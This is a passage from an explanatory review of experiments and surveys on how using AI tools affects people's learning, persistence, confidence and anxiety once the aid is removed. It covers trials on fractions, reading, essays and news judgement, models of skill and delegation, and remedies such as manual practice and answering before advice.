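In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped significantly more questions than the controls (8% against 1%, p = 0.008). These rates correspond to about 20 of 255 questions in the AI group and two or three of 249 in the control group, so a few people could have produced much of the difference. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The difference was still significant, at 6% against 1%, when they removed the two lowest scorers from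 the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

The instructions may also have contributed. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues urged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to use the chatbot however they liked, including for answers. In the reading experiment, too, only the controls were advised to take their time. That advice may have made them slower to give up, regardless of any effect the chatbot had on the other group.

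One of the three final fraction problems was also an exact repeat from the practice phase. The controls had tried it themselves and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, while someone in the AI group might only have copied the answer. So the final score may partly reflect how well people remembered that problem, which is a narrower form of learning than skill with fractions.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why a chatbot might reduce persistence, though their experiments measured neither. People who have received answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long. They may also have struggled through too few problems to know what they can manage, which would affect their self-efficacy.

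### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the chatbot. Comparing them by main use suggests that asking the chatbot for answers caused the harm.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved unaided | Skipped unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
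| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Answer-seekers solved significantly fewer problems than hint-seekers and skipped significantly more. The groups had performed similarly on the unaided pretest, so it seems that answer-seekers did not start out worse at fractions.

But people chose how to use the chatbot, and a pretest of three easy problems is a poor measure of who will persevere with harder ones. The 37 people who never used the chatbot worked alone throughout, as the controls did, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. The most likely explanation is that people who ignore an offer of easy answers are more capable or determined than average, a difference the pretest did not detect. Those who asked the chatbot for answers may have done badly because they were less capable or determined to begin with.

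The Turkish trial provides stronger evidence for the contrast, because the researchers assigned students either a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints. However, GPT Tutor, which gave hints, also had the correct solutions, while GPT Base was wrong about half the time. GPT Base's errors of logic did not carry over to the exam, which suggests that accuracy was the less important difference.

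Not every hint protects learning, though. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order. In this companion to the puzzle experiment with small and large penalties for hints, the researchers varied how much each hint revealed. As in that experiment, everyone worked unaided before and after a 20-minute phase in which some could ask a simulated AI for help. The AI gave one group the correct position of one object per request, and another group the correct positions of three. People lost a fifth of a point for each request if they then solved the puzzle.

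Three-object hints helped while they were available, and people offered them did about as well afterwards as the controls, who had never had AI. One-object hints brought no immediate benefit, and people offered them did somewhat worse afterwards than the controls (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suspect that the smaller hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Some only repeated the clues. The puzzle hints also gave away part of the answer, whereas GPT Tutor asked students to show their work and explained where they had gone wrong. Both kinds of help are called "hints", but findings about one may not apply to the other.

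Wu and colleagues also compared people by how often they asked for help. The 24 heaviest users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle. People with similar starting scores who had used no AI placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as their own comparison group, or slightly better.

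This comparison has the same weakness as the one between answer-seekers and hint-seekers. Wu and colleagues matched people on speed and accuracy in the first phase but could not match them on determination. The comparison group also appears to include people who were offered hints but never took one, and such people did best in the fraction experiment.

### Feeling more able than the results justify

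Some of the people who learned least in the puzzle experiment felt they had learned a good deal. Wu and colleagues split participants into a stronger and a weaker half by their scores before the AI was available. Among those offered three-object hints, the weaker half agreed more strongly than the stronger half that they had "found a strategy" (average ratings of 4.37 and 4.04), but placed fewer objects correctly per minute in the final phase (2.63 against 5.19).

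Without AI, the two halves rated themselves almost equally (4.13 and 4.06), and their final scores were closer together, at 3.36 and 4.82. The AI may have made weaker people overestimate themselves, perhaps because they took credit for puzzles that it had half solved. Each half of each group had only about 20 people, so the difference in ratings is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the much larger Turkish trial, in which students with GPT Tutor also overestimated what they had gained.

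Several hours of working with ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at predicting when it would fail. Wiles and colleagues asked them how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. On the four problems it could not solve, those who had just worked with ChatGPT rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the controls did.

### A trial in which AI users learned more

In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported the opposite of what Bastani and colleagues had found with GPT Base (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write a 500-word essay about it. Some students were allowed to use any AI tool they liked, and about two-thirds of them did so. Everyone then took a short knowledge test without help.

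Students in the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the controls, whose average was 56.3%. When all the students returned about a week later, the AI group still scored 5.1 points higher. The AI group's second essays, written without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

The tests had only five questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of a question. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often during the first test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. The advantage was still there a week later, and neither the short tests nor the rule-breaking accounts for that.

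This trial's results probably differ from the others' because the AI took over different work. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, and the test then covered facts and concepts rather than writing. In the fraction experiments, and for students who copied from GPT Base, the chatbot did the work that participants later had to do alone.

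How students used the AI seemed to matter here as well. About half of the users mainly asked it to explain things, and their higher test scores lasted. About a third had it write for them. Their first essays were better than the controls', but the advantage disappeared when they wrote unaided. As in the other trials, students chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference in results.

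### Judging news over four weeks

Most of these trials tested knowledge or problem solving. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement directly by asking people to tell real news from fake over four weeks. It had no control group that never had AI help, so it is a before-and-after study, not a randomised trial.

The 67 participants attended sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they first judged four news items alone, two real and two fabricated. Each item had a headline and a picture. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to argue them out of any wrong answers. Finally, they judged new items alone.

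The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by about 21 percentage points on average. On the new items that followed, accuracy fell from session to session and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fabricated items, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

If the chatbot had damaged people's ability to judge news, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions, before talking to it again. Their accuracy then was 6.8 points lower after four weeks, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or fatigue caused the steeper fall after each conversation.

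Even that contrast is uncertain. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points per fortnight after the conversations and by 3.5 points before them, each with a standard error of 2.2. A rough test of the difference gives

(7.7 − 3.5) ÷ √(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 1.35,

or p = 0.18. The two declines may be the same, in which case they could have a cause that has nothing to do with the chatbot. People may have grown bored with the study, or the later items may have been harder. The researchers divided only 49 items among the sessions, and without a control group judging the same items there is no way to check.

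Tiredness within a session could also have caused the 15-point drop, since each session lasted about 40 minutes. But the first session was just as long, so people would need to have tired more easily in the later ones. The last stage did grow from four items to six after the first session, but two extra items seem unlikely to account for the drop.

Rani and colleagues also looked for styles of conversation that might help people learn. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better afterwards at spotting fabricated items on their own (a correlation of 0.29). But this style correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with their accuracy before the conversations. Part of the link may therefore exist because people who were already good at the task had a different kind of conversation. The researchers tested many styles, so some correlations of this size would arise by chance.

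Many participants thought they had learned something. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical at first but later credited the AI with teaching them, although the group as a whole showed no improvement at any unaided stage.

### Missed learning, fatigue, effort and decay

People in these experiments used the aid only briefly, from a few minutes in the fraction experiments to four lessons in Turkey. Most of the experiments tested them right after the aid was removed. Only Contractor and Reyes compared an AI group with controls after a delay, and they found a benefit. Nobody has yet shown that the losses in the other trials would last a week.

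Fatigue is a poor explanation for the gaps between randomised groups. In the fraction and classroom trials, the controls had done more of the work themselves and should have been more tired by the end, yet they did better. Fatigue could still explain the results of the news study, where everyone had the chatbot.

Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation, especially in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Participants received the same pay whether they solved every problem or skipped them all, and someone who has just lost a helper may see little reason to keep trying. Paying for correct answers in the final phase would show how much of the gap comes from motivation. The Turkish students had a reason to try because the exam counted towards their grades, but the GPT Base group still scored lower. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in that trial.

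Missed learning fits the classroom result and the software engineers' quiz best. In the fraction and reading experiments it means something slightly different, because the adults had been taught both skills at school. The control participants probably refreshed an old skill by using it, while people who copied answers started the final problems without that practice.

None of the trials demonstrates skill decay. In the second fraction experiment, answer-seekers' solve rate was 11 percentage points lower at the end than in the pretest, but two of the three final problems needed several steps, while the pretest contained only one-step problems. People are also unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues call for longer experiments because they do not know whether the effects they found would build up or fade with daily use.

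## Anxiety and loss of confidence without AI

The randomised trials mostly measured what people could do after losing access to a chatbot, and seldom how they felt about working without it. Evidence about those feelings comes mainly from questionnaires, many of which use ideas from earlier research on mobile phones.

### From phone anxiety to AI dependence

*Nomophobia*, short for "no-mobile-phone phobia", is the anxiety people feel when they cannot use their phone. It is not a phobia in the psychiatric sense. In experiments, people separated from their smartphones have shown discomfort, anxiety and physical signs of stress, according to *Conceptualizing “Noaiphobia”* (Trabelsi, Bouchiba and colleagues, 2026). But a phone mainly provides communication and entertainment, while AI can do part of a task. Losing AI therefore makes the task harder, which can be stressful for anybody.

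Researchers have based scales of AI dependence on several older models. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a five-item scale that draws on psychiatric criteria for dependence. One item is "I feel unprotected when I do not have access to AI", and another concerns "being left behind in my tasks or projects". Chen, Wang and colleagues based a 20-item scale on theories of problematic internet use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted a scale of emotional dependence on other people.

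People can agree with such statements without ever having lost access to AI. Their answers may then be predictions of how they would feel, and people can be wrong about that.

### Students' fear of working without AI

Junga Kim, Chunsik Lee and Joon Soo Lim coined the word *noAIphobia* for the anxiety students feel when they lose AI tools they depend on. *NoAIphobia* (Dolan, 2026) describes their survey of 393 American students, all of whom had used generative AI for coursework that semester. The students' average age was about 29, and roughly half were postgraduates.

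Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about their dependence on AI, their noAIphobia, their reasons for using AI, academic integrity, their fear that others would judge them for using AI, and whether they meant to continue using it. In *Dataset for AI dependence model*, Lee and Kim (2025) give the method of analysis as partial least squares structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of which attitudes they think lead to which, then estimate the strength of each link.

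The strongest predictor of dependence on AI was the fear of falling behind classmates who use it, followed by the wish to save time and then the wish for better work. More dependent students reported more noAIphobia (anxiety about being without AI) and more fear of looking lazy or dishonest, especially if they cared a lot about academic integrity. Students with more noAIphobia were keener to keep using AI, while those who feared judgement were less keen.

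Lee told Dolan, "We believe that AI's long-term deskilling effect may manifest as noAIphobia". That is possible, but the questionnaire did not test skill, and a capable student might also dread losing AI if everyone else in the class kept it.

Feng and Sudiarta, in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Supported Learning Collaboration* (2026), asked more directly about working alone. They surveyed 212 students, recruited through WeChat groups, at two universities in central China. Students rated how much AI took part in their learning, how hard they found it to study independently, and how anxious they felt about reading and writing without AI. One item was "I fear reading lengthy texts without AI support".

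Students who involved AI more reported lower self-efficacy, and those with lower self-efficacy reported more anxiety. In the researchers' model, a student one standard deviation higher on AI involvement was 0.529 standard deviations worse on self-efficacy. With AI involvement held constant, each standard deviation of lower self-efficacy went with 0.356 more reading anxiety and 0.345 more writing anxiety. The route from AI to reading anxiety through self-efficacy therefore has a strength of

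0.529 × 0.356 = 0.188.

A further 0.294 did not pass through self-efficacy, so this route makes up about two-fifths of the total link.

Feng and Sudiarta call their middle measure "reduced" self-efficacy, but they measured it only once, so they could not observe a reduction. Some of its items also resemble the anxiety items, which may explain part of the link between self-efficacy and writing anxiety. For example, a student who struggles to "express clearly what I have learned in written assignments" will probably also agree with "I doubt my ability to express my ideas clearly without AI support".

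### Confidence and worries about skill at work

In April 2026 a journal of the American Psychological Association published a study by Sarah Baldeo of 1,923 workers in North America who used generative AI for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. According to ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), the company Baldeo runs, 58% agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". People who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning than those who accepted them with little revision.

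The participants decided how much to revise. Someone who knows the work well has reason to feel confident and can also see what needs changing, so knowledge could explain both the confidence and the revisions. People in the art task often rejected advice that would have corrected them, so rejecting a suggestion is not always good judgement. Baldeo recruited partly through LinkedIn and direct invitations, according to AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance On GenAI Is Linked To Lower Confidence*, so the 58% may not hold for workers in general.

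Lenharo reported that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in an American survey feared losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), where the question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?" This doesn't specify whose skills are at risk, so a doctor might have been thinking of trainees or of the profession as a whole. Among patients, who have no clinical skills to lose, 68% were also concerned.

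The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients online in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software. With samples of that size, the gap between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 by a rough test). Concern evidently did not keep doctors away from AI, since the share who used it at work at least weekly rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026.

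Such percentages depend on what counts as worry. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* describes another survey, in which 88% of doctors had "at least mild apprehension" about skill loss. When asked about today's medical students and residents, 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned.

A high "anxiety" score on any of these surveys can come from feelings with quite different causes. One way to tell them apart is to consider what would relieve each one.

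| Feeling | Example | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision anxiety | A doctor dreads making a diagnosis without the software | Good reason to trust one's own judgement |
| Fear of falling behind | A student expects classmates with AI to get better marks | Everyone else losing AI too |
| Worry about skill loss | A radiologist wonders whether she could still work alone | A test that shows her skill has lasted |
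| Frustration at an outage | A programmer will now miss a deadline | More time, or the service coming back |

Only the first is decision anxiety. The programmer may be able to write the code but resent the extra hours. The radiologist may worry most while her software is working well, because she never has to find out how well she can work without it.

### Does AI use cause anxiety, or does anxiety lead people to AI?

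Feng and Sudiarta's figures fit the opposite story about as well as their own. Suppose that anxiety about reading lowers students' self-efficacy, and that low self-efficacy leads them to use AI. With the correlations Feng and Sudiarta report, the reversed route has a strength of

0.511 × 0.383 = 0.196,

slightly more than the 0.188 of the original. The results for writing barely change either, from 0.183 to 0.185. The data cannot show which order is right, because the students answered every question at the same time. Feng and Sudiarta acknowledge this, although elsewhere they write that AI "significantly" reduces self-efficacy.

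The students also supplied all the answers themselves. Someone in a gloomy mood may give worse ratings throughout, which creates correlations between things that have no effect on each other. In this survey, a single common factor accounted for 40% of the variation in the answers. Feng and Sudiarta treat anything under 50% as acceptable, but mood or answering habits could still have affected the results considerably.

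Wen, Lei and Liu (2025) provide the best survey evidence that dependence on AI comes before lower confidence. In *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, they surveyed 1,108 employees three times at six-month intervals. Employees who were one standard deviation more dependent on AI at the start had 0.38 standard deviations less self-efficacy at work six months later. Wen and colleagues adjusted for how much people used AI, so the result concerns dependence rather than the amount of use.

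But the researchers did not measure self-efficacy at the start. Employees who doubted themselves in December may have doubted themselves just as much in June, and grown dependent on AI for that reason. To test for a decline, researchers would need to measure self-efficacy and dependence on AI in both months, and check whether dependent people lost more confidence than others who began at the same level.

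Students' own accounts also suggest that some kinds of AI use cause distress. *Between support and substitution*, a study of students of Spanish in China, found that those who let AI do their work were more anxious about both learning and their careers. Using AI as a helper in class had no significant link with either kind of anxiety. One student who let AI solve problems could not follow its reasoning and became frustrated and more anxious. The career anxiety is separate, since students who saw how well AI translates feared it would take their jobs.

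Anxiety probably also leads people to use AI. Anxious people often look for reassurance, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* treats dependence on AI as an example of this "safety-seeking". AI often does relieve anxiety. *The positive psychology of AI*, a review of research on English learners, concludes that AI tools make most learners less anxious, partly because they can practise in private. There are exceptions. In one study, students' anxiety about speaking rose from 15.3 to 16.8 after they practised with AI.

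If AI relieves an anxiety that people already had, the anxiety may come back when the AI is gone. A student who was afraid of speaking English before AI and felt calm with it might become afraid again without it. She would only have returned to her starting level, although the change would look like harm. The aided group in the first worked example also mostly returned to its starting level when its accuracy dropped.

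In *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence Dependency*, Dinushya, Manoj and Abbas (2026) studied 372 employees of Indian IT start-ups and found that those who were less able to tolerate uncertainty tended to be more dependent on AI (r = 0.48). This intolerance probably develops before people start using AI. Remote workers were more dependent than office workers, though the two groups tolerated uncertainty about equally well. Remote workers may turn to AI because they have no colleague nearby to ask.

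The same study's results on confidence are unusable. Dinushya and colleagues first say that a high score on their confidence scale means low confidence, then interpret high scores as high confidence. If the first description is correct, less confident employees depended on AI less, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

A third factor, such as pressure at university, may increase both anxiety and AI use. In Wang and colleagues' survey of 1,623 Chinese students, general anxiety correlated more strongly with academic stress (0.56) than with AI dependence (0.32). Allowing for stress reduces the link between dependence and anxiety to about 0.22. Wang and colleagues also estimated a chain in which stress leads to AI dependence, dependence lowers self-efficacy, and low self-efficacy leads to burnout. This chain was statistically significant but accounted for less than 1% of the total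 link between stress and burnout (0.007 of 0.788).

*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* distinguishes between students who use AI often because it helps them learn and students who depend on its reassurance before they trust a decision. A survey that counts only hours of use would not separate frequent use from dependence.

### Experiments with and without AI

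Trabelsi and colleagues measured stress directly in 18 Tunisian sports science students who used AI every day. The students had five minutes to write ten lines in French about how the body produces energy. After a ten-minute rest, they repeated the task with AI on their phones.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate (beats per minute) | 93 | 77 |
| Stress rating (0 to 100) | 73 | 28 |

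The differences are very large, but every student worked without AI first. By the second attempt, they had already written about the topic once and were used to being observed. Trabelsi and colleagues chose this order so that students could not memorise the AI's text and reuse it. They acknowledge that this order makes the effect of AI impossible to isolate, and that writing without AI takes more effort in any case. The students' phones were also switched off during the first task and in use during the second, so some of the stress could be ordinary nomophobia, or anxiety about being without a phone.

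The students knew beforehand that they would start without AI, and none lost it partway through the task, so their situation was more like an exam than an outage. Trabelsi and colleagues predict that distress will be greater in people who depend more on AI, and small or absent in people who don't use it. Testing this would be useful, because if non-users found the unaided task just as stressful, the difficulty of writing would be enough to explain the result.

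An experiment on confidence came closer to testing a real withdrawal of AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes how Yidan Yin and colleagues gave about 270 professionals two writing tasks similar to their daily work. For the first task, the researchers assigned some to write by hand, some to develop their own ideas with AI, and some to copy and paste the AI's answer. Everyone did the second task without AI.

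After the first task, people who had copied from AI reported nearly 10% lower self-efficacy than those who had written without it. Their self-efficacy was still lower after the second task, when everyone had worked alone. They had enjoyed copying, but once they had to write for themselves, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had never had AI. Those who had developed their own ideas with AI showed no meaningful loss of confidence.

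This is the best evidence that using AI can itself reduce confidence, because the participants did not choose how to use it. They may have lost confidence partly because they compared their own text with the AI's polished text. People who wrote both texts themselves had also warmed up by writing the first. Yin suggests another reason, that workers who watch AI do their job well start to feel they are not needed. In its account, Penn State infers that the loss is hard to undo, but the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so participants' confidence might have returned by the next day.

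No published experiment appears to have taken AI away during a decision task and compared people's anxiety with that of a control group that never had AI help. Other trials recorded skipped problems and slower decisions, but these could have causes other than anxiety.

### Why confidence and competence can differ

People who work with AI can gain or lose confidence while their skill stays the same. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory, self-efficacy grows when people succeed at something and believe that they did it themselves. Working with AI makes it harder to tell who deserves the credit. Feng and Sudiarta suggest that students who give the AI all the credit come to undervalue what they can do. People may also take credit for the AI's work, as some of the weaker puzzle solvers apparently did.

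In an invented example, Maria and Tom each make 100 decisions after losing a decision aid, and estimate their chance of being right on each one.

| | Average confidence | Correct decisions | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| Tom | 85% | 65% | +20 points |

A questionnaire about anxiety would probably identify Maria as the one who suffered from losing the aid, but Tom makes 35 mistakes to her 20. If their employer gave the aid back only to those who felt they needed it, Tom would keep working without it.

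The people in Yin's experiment who copied from AI may, like Maria, have lost confidence but not skill, since professionals are unlikely to become worse writers in half an hour. The pilots in Gillen's study were more like Tom because they overrated their flying. Someone like Maria may ask colleagues to check decisions she could safely make alone, or delay those decisions until it is too late. Someone like Tom has no reason to ask for help or to practise.

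Anxiety can also affect the decision itself. Wang and colleagues note that chronic anxiety can interfere with concentration and working memory, so a person who knows what to do may still do it badly. But nervousness may make people more careful, as when a nurse giving a drug without the scanner reads the label twice.

Over time, low confidence could weaken people's skills if they avoid working alone and so get less practice. An experiment on personal goals suggests that how people feel about AI's help can change what they later do. Chi (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 people either write their own goals or receive goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and better formulated, but people felt less committed to them. Two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared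 with 47% of the others. People who began with low self-efficacy had the largest drop in feeling that the goals were their own, and Chi considers them the most likely to ask AI for help.

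## Remedies from manual practice to guided AI help

Lost skill or confidence does the most harm to people who will have to decide without the aid, which some users rarely have to do. Remedies take time or money, or reduce the aid's benefit, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often the aid is unavailable and what is at stake when it is.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Suppose an aid improves decisions by G points while it works, compared with people who never had it, and its users do L points worse than those people when it is absent. Suppose also that it is absent for a share q of decisions, each of which matters k times as much as an ordinary one. The aid still pays if

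(1 − q) × G > q × k × L, or q < G ÷ (G + kL).

In the investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues, players given the aid scored 11.5 points more than the controls when they had it and 3.2 points less when they didn't. If all decisions matter equally, the aid is a net benefit as long as it is absent for less than 11.5 ÷ (11.5 + 3.2) = 78% of them. If decisions during outages matter ten times as much, the limit is 11.5 ÷ (11.5 + 32) = 26%. Few aids are missing that often, so on these figures an employer should keep the aid. A remedy that takes little time or money could still be worthwhile, because it might reduce the loss without giving up much of the gain.

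The calculation treats L as fixed, but the loss may grow. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that followed students before and after they began using AI and compared them with students who had not yet started. Six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18%, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18–24%, took about two years to appear. Students reported their own start dates, and the comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have developed alike. If L in the investment example grew to 10 points, the limit at tenfold stakes would drop from 26% to 10%.

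L may also be larger in a short outage. Bauer's players were about 5 points behind the controls just after losing the aid, a gap that would put the limit at 19% for tenfold stakes.

Outages can coincide with hard cases, such as when changed conditions force a company to withdraw a predictive model. The factor k accounts for higher stakes but not for the greater difficulty of these cases, which could increase L.

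The sum also assumes people know when the aid is gone. If an alarm fails silently, people may keep waiting for it and do worse than they would alone, as the British breast-screening readers did on cancers the AI had missed. G includes such failures only if they occur as often during the test as in normal use, and a short trial of a reliable aid may contain none.

### How skill and reliance can feed each other

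One reason for L to grow is a vicious circle like the one among the Finnish accountants, in which fading skill leads to more reliance and less practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loop with two quantities that range from 0 to 1: a person's skill at working alone, *s*, and the share of tasks they give to an AI, *p*. The AI has a fixed skill, *a*. In slightly simplified notation, their equations are

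change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s]

change in delegation = c × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves and lose skill through the tasks they delegate, and *d* sets how strongly skill decays. In the second, they delegate more when the AI's expected error is smaller than their own, and *c* sets how quickly they adjust. The factors in front of the square brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

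Take a person and an AI that both have a skill of 0.5, with d = 2. If the person delegates 40% of tasks, the bracket in the first equation is

0.6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1,

so their skill falls. The AI is now better than they are, so they delegate more, learn less and eventually hand over everything. If they start by delegating 20%, the bracket is +0.2. Their skill rises above the AI's, they delegate less and they end up working alone. The dividing line for this person is one third of tasks.

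A better AI lowers the amount of initial delegation that leads to full dependence. With an AI skill of 0.7, even the person who starts by delegating 20% ends up fully dependent. People with little skill are the most vulnerable, since a modest amount of delegation is enough to start the decline. Huang and Vishnoi conclude that independent practice matters most early on.

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data about people, and some of its results follow directly from its assumptions. In the model, anyone who practises alone for long enough becomes perfect, so they must eventually overtake any imperfect AI. In work where the AI is better than a person could ever become, people who avoid it might never catch up. The basic model also assumes that people learn nothing from work they delegate, unlike the customer-support workers who seemed to learn from suggested replies. When Huang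 and Vishnoi add such learning, people can still end up dependent on the AI, but they keep some skill.

In the model, delegating a fixed share of tasks can interrupt the loop. If the person in the example always delegates 40% of tasks, whatever the AI's results, their skill settles at 0.43 instead of falling to zero. A fixed amount of unaided work could therefore limit the loss of skill, even if it did not prevent all of it.

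Employers may not want to pay for such practice. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who fully understands that AI will erode a worker's skill but may still choose to use it, because the gains come first and the losses later. The worker then ends up less productive than before. This happens in a wider range of cases when the decision-maker is more impatient. By this argument, better information will not always protect skills, and a regulator or professional body may have to require practice.

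Recovery could also be slow if people wait until an aid fails before practising without it. Another model, *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), predicts that people may regain unaided performance more slowly than they lost it. That prediction is untested, but the Finnish accountants were still rebuilding their skills about two years after losing their program.

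### Regular practice without the aid

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The FAA similarly advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand.

The evidence for manual practice is mostly indirect, such as the link between pilots' recent hand-flying and their accuracy. Alternating between aided and unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. Colonoscopy doctors in both Poland and Japan alternated, and unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan.

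Practising on real decisions also has a price, which the figures from Bauer's experiment can illustrate. Suppose the aid is missing for 2% of decisions, which matter ten times as much as the rest, and people practise alone on another 5%. They score about 10 points lower on the practice decisions than they would with the aid, which costs 0.5 points on average. To recover that cost, practice must reduce the loss during outages by 2.5 points:

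2% × 10 × 2.5 points = 0.5 points.

That is most of the 3.2-point loss, which is a lot to expect from practice. Staff could avoid harmful mistakes by practising on old cases with known answers, or on live cases in which a mistake does little harm. Bainbridge pointed out that simulated practice is also limited, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She therefore wanted training for unknown faults to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

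### Deliberate failures and warnings

Practice alone does little for people who have stopped checking an aid that is still on. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a remedy in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some experienced rare failures of the aid during training. The researchers then recorded how much information participants looked up to verify its recommendations.

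Participants generally checked too little, but those who had experienced failures checked significantly more. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. But Bahner and colleagues thought the training might not be enough to prevent such errors of commission, because people can look up the right information and still misread it.

The 18 players in Bauer's experiment who saw the model's first prediction fail accidentally received a version of this training, and they seemed to do better after the model was withdrawn. Seeing an aid fail may protect learning as well as attention, though both experiments were small. It may also make people reluctant to use a good aid, as it did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. An employer who stages failures should probably also show staff how often the aid is right.

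Warning people takes much less effort than staging failures. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to detect lies in transcripts from a game show. When people had a poor AI adviser and weren't told its quality, they detected the truth less often than they could on their own. Their accuracy recovered when the researchers revealed how good the adviser was.

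This supports telling people how accurate an aid is, but people who know its accuracy may still use it badly. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their AI was right and still did worse than they would have by following it every time. Caosun and Aral cite decades of research in aviation and medical monitoring showing that neither experience nor training reliably eliminates automation bias. A warning may stop someone from following bad advice, but it gives them no practice at finding the right answer.

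### A first answer before advice

People get more practice if they must give their own answer before seeing any advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, in which an interface makes people think before they can accept a machine's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. It is less certain that cognitive forcing also preserves skill after the AI is withdrawn, partly because people who know advice is coming may not try hard on the first answer.

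Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a related rule and found that it may have backfired. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had to read alone for 10 minutes before they could use it, and a control group had only the text. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

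Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the controls. Those who had to read first scored only 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance. The reading-first group did 0.21 standard deviations worse than the group that had the tutor throughout, although Fischer and colleagues had predicted it would do better. This difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.066).

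Students with unrestricted access gradually used the tutor more as they read, while those who had to wait sent a burst of longer messages as soon as it became available. Fischer and colleagues think this burst disrupted their learning. But the rule also cut their time with the tutor from 25 minutes to 15, so the trial cannot separate the effect of waiting from that of having less help. Students also had to read first, not answer a question, and the tutor explained a text instead of solving the test for them, so the result does not refute a first-answer rule. It does show that delaying help does not always improve learning.

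Developers can also change the advice itself. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested an aid that showed evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. The aid did not significantly improve decisions, and people made little use of the evidence.

Adapting AI help to the person has produced better results. Harvard's engineering school describes an aid by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that gives a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer, depending on the person's estimated skill, how much they enjoy thinking hard and how confident the AI is. The researchers built one version to improve accuracy and another to promote learning. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise for fictional patients. They chose correctly more often with the accuracy version than with an aid that always gave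 a recommendation and an explanation. They had the system's support when they made these decisions, so the result does not establish that people could decide better alone.

### Chess students with a help button

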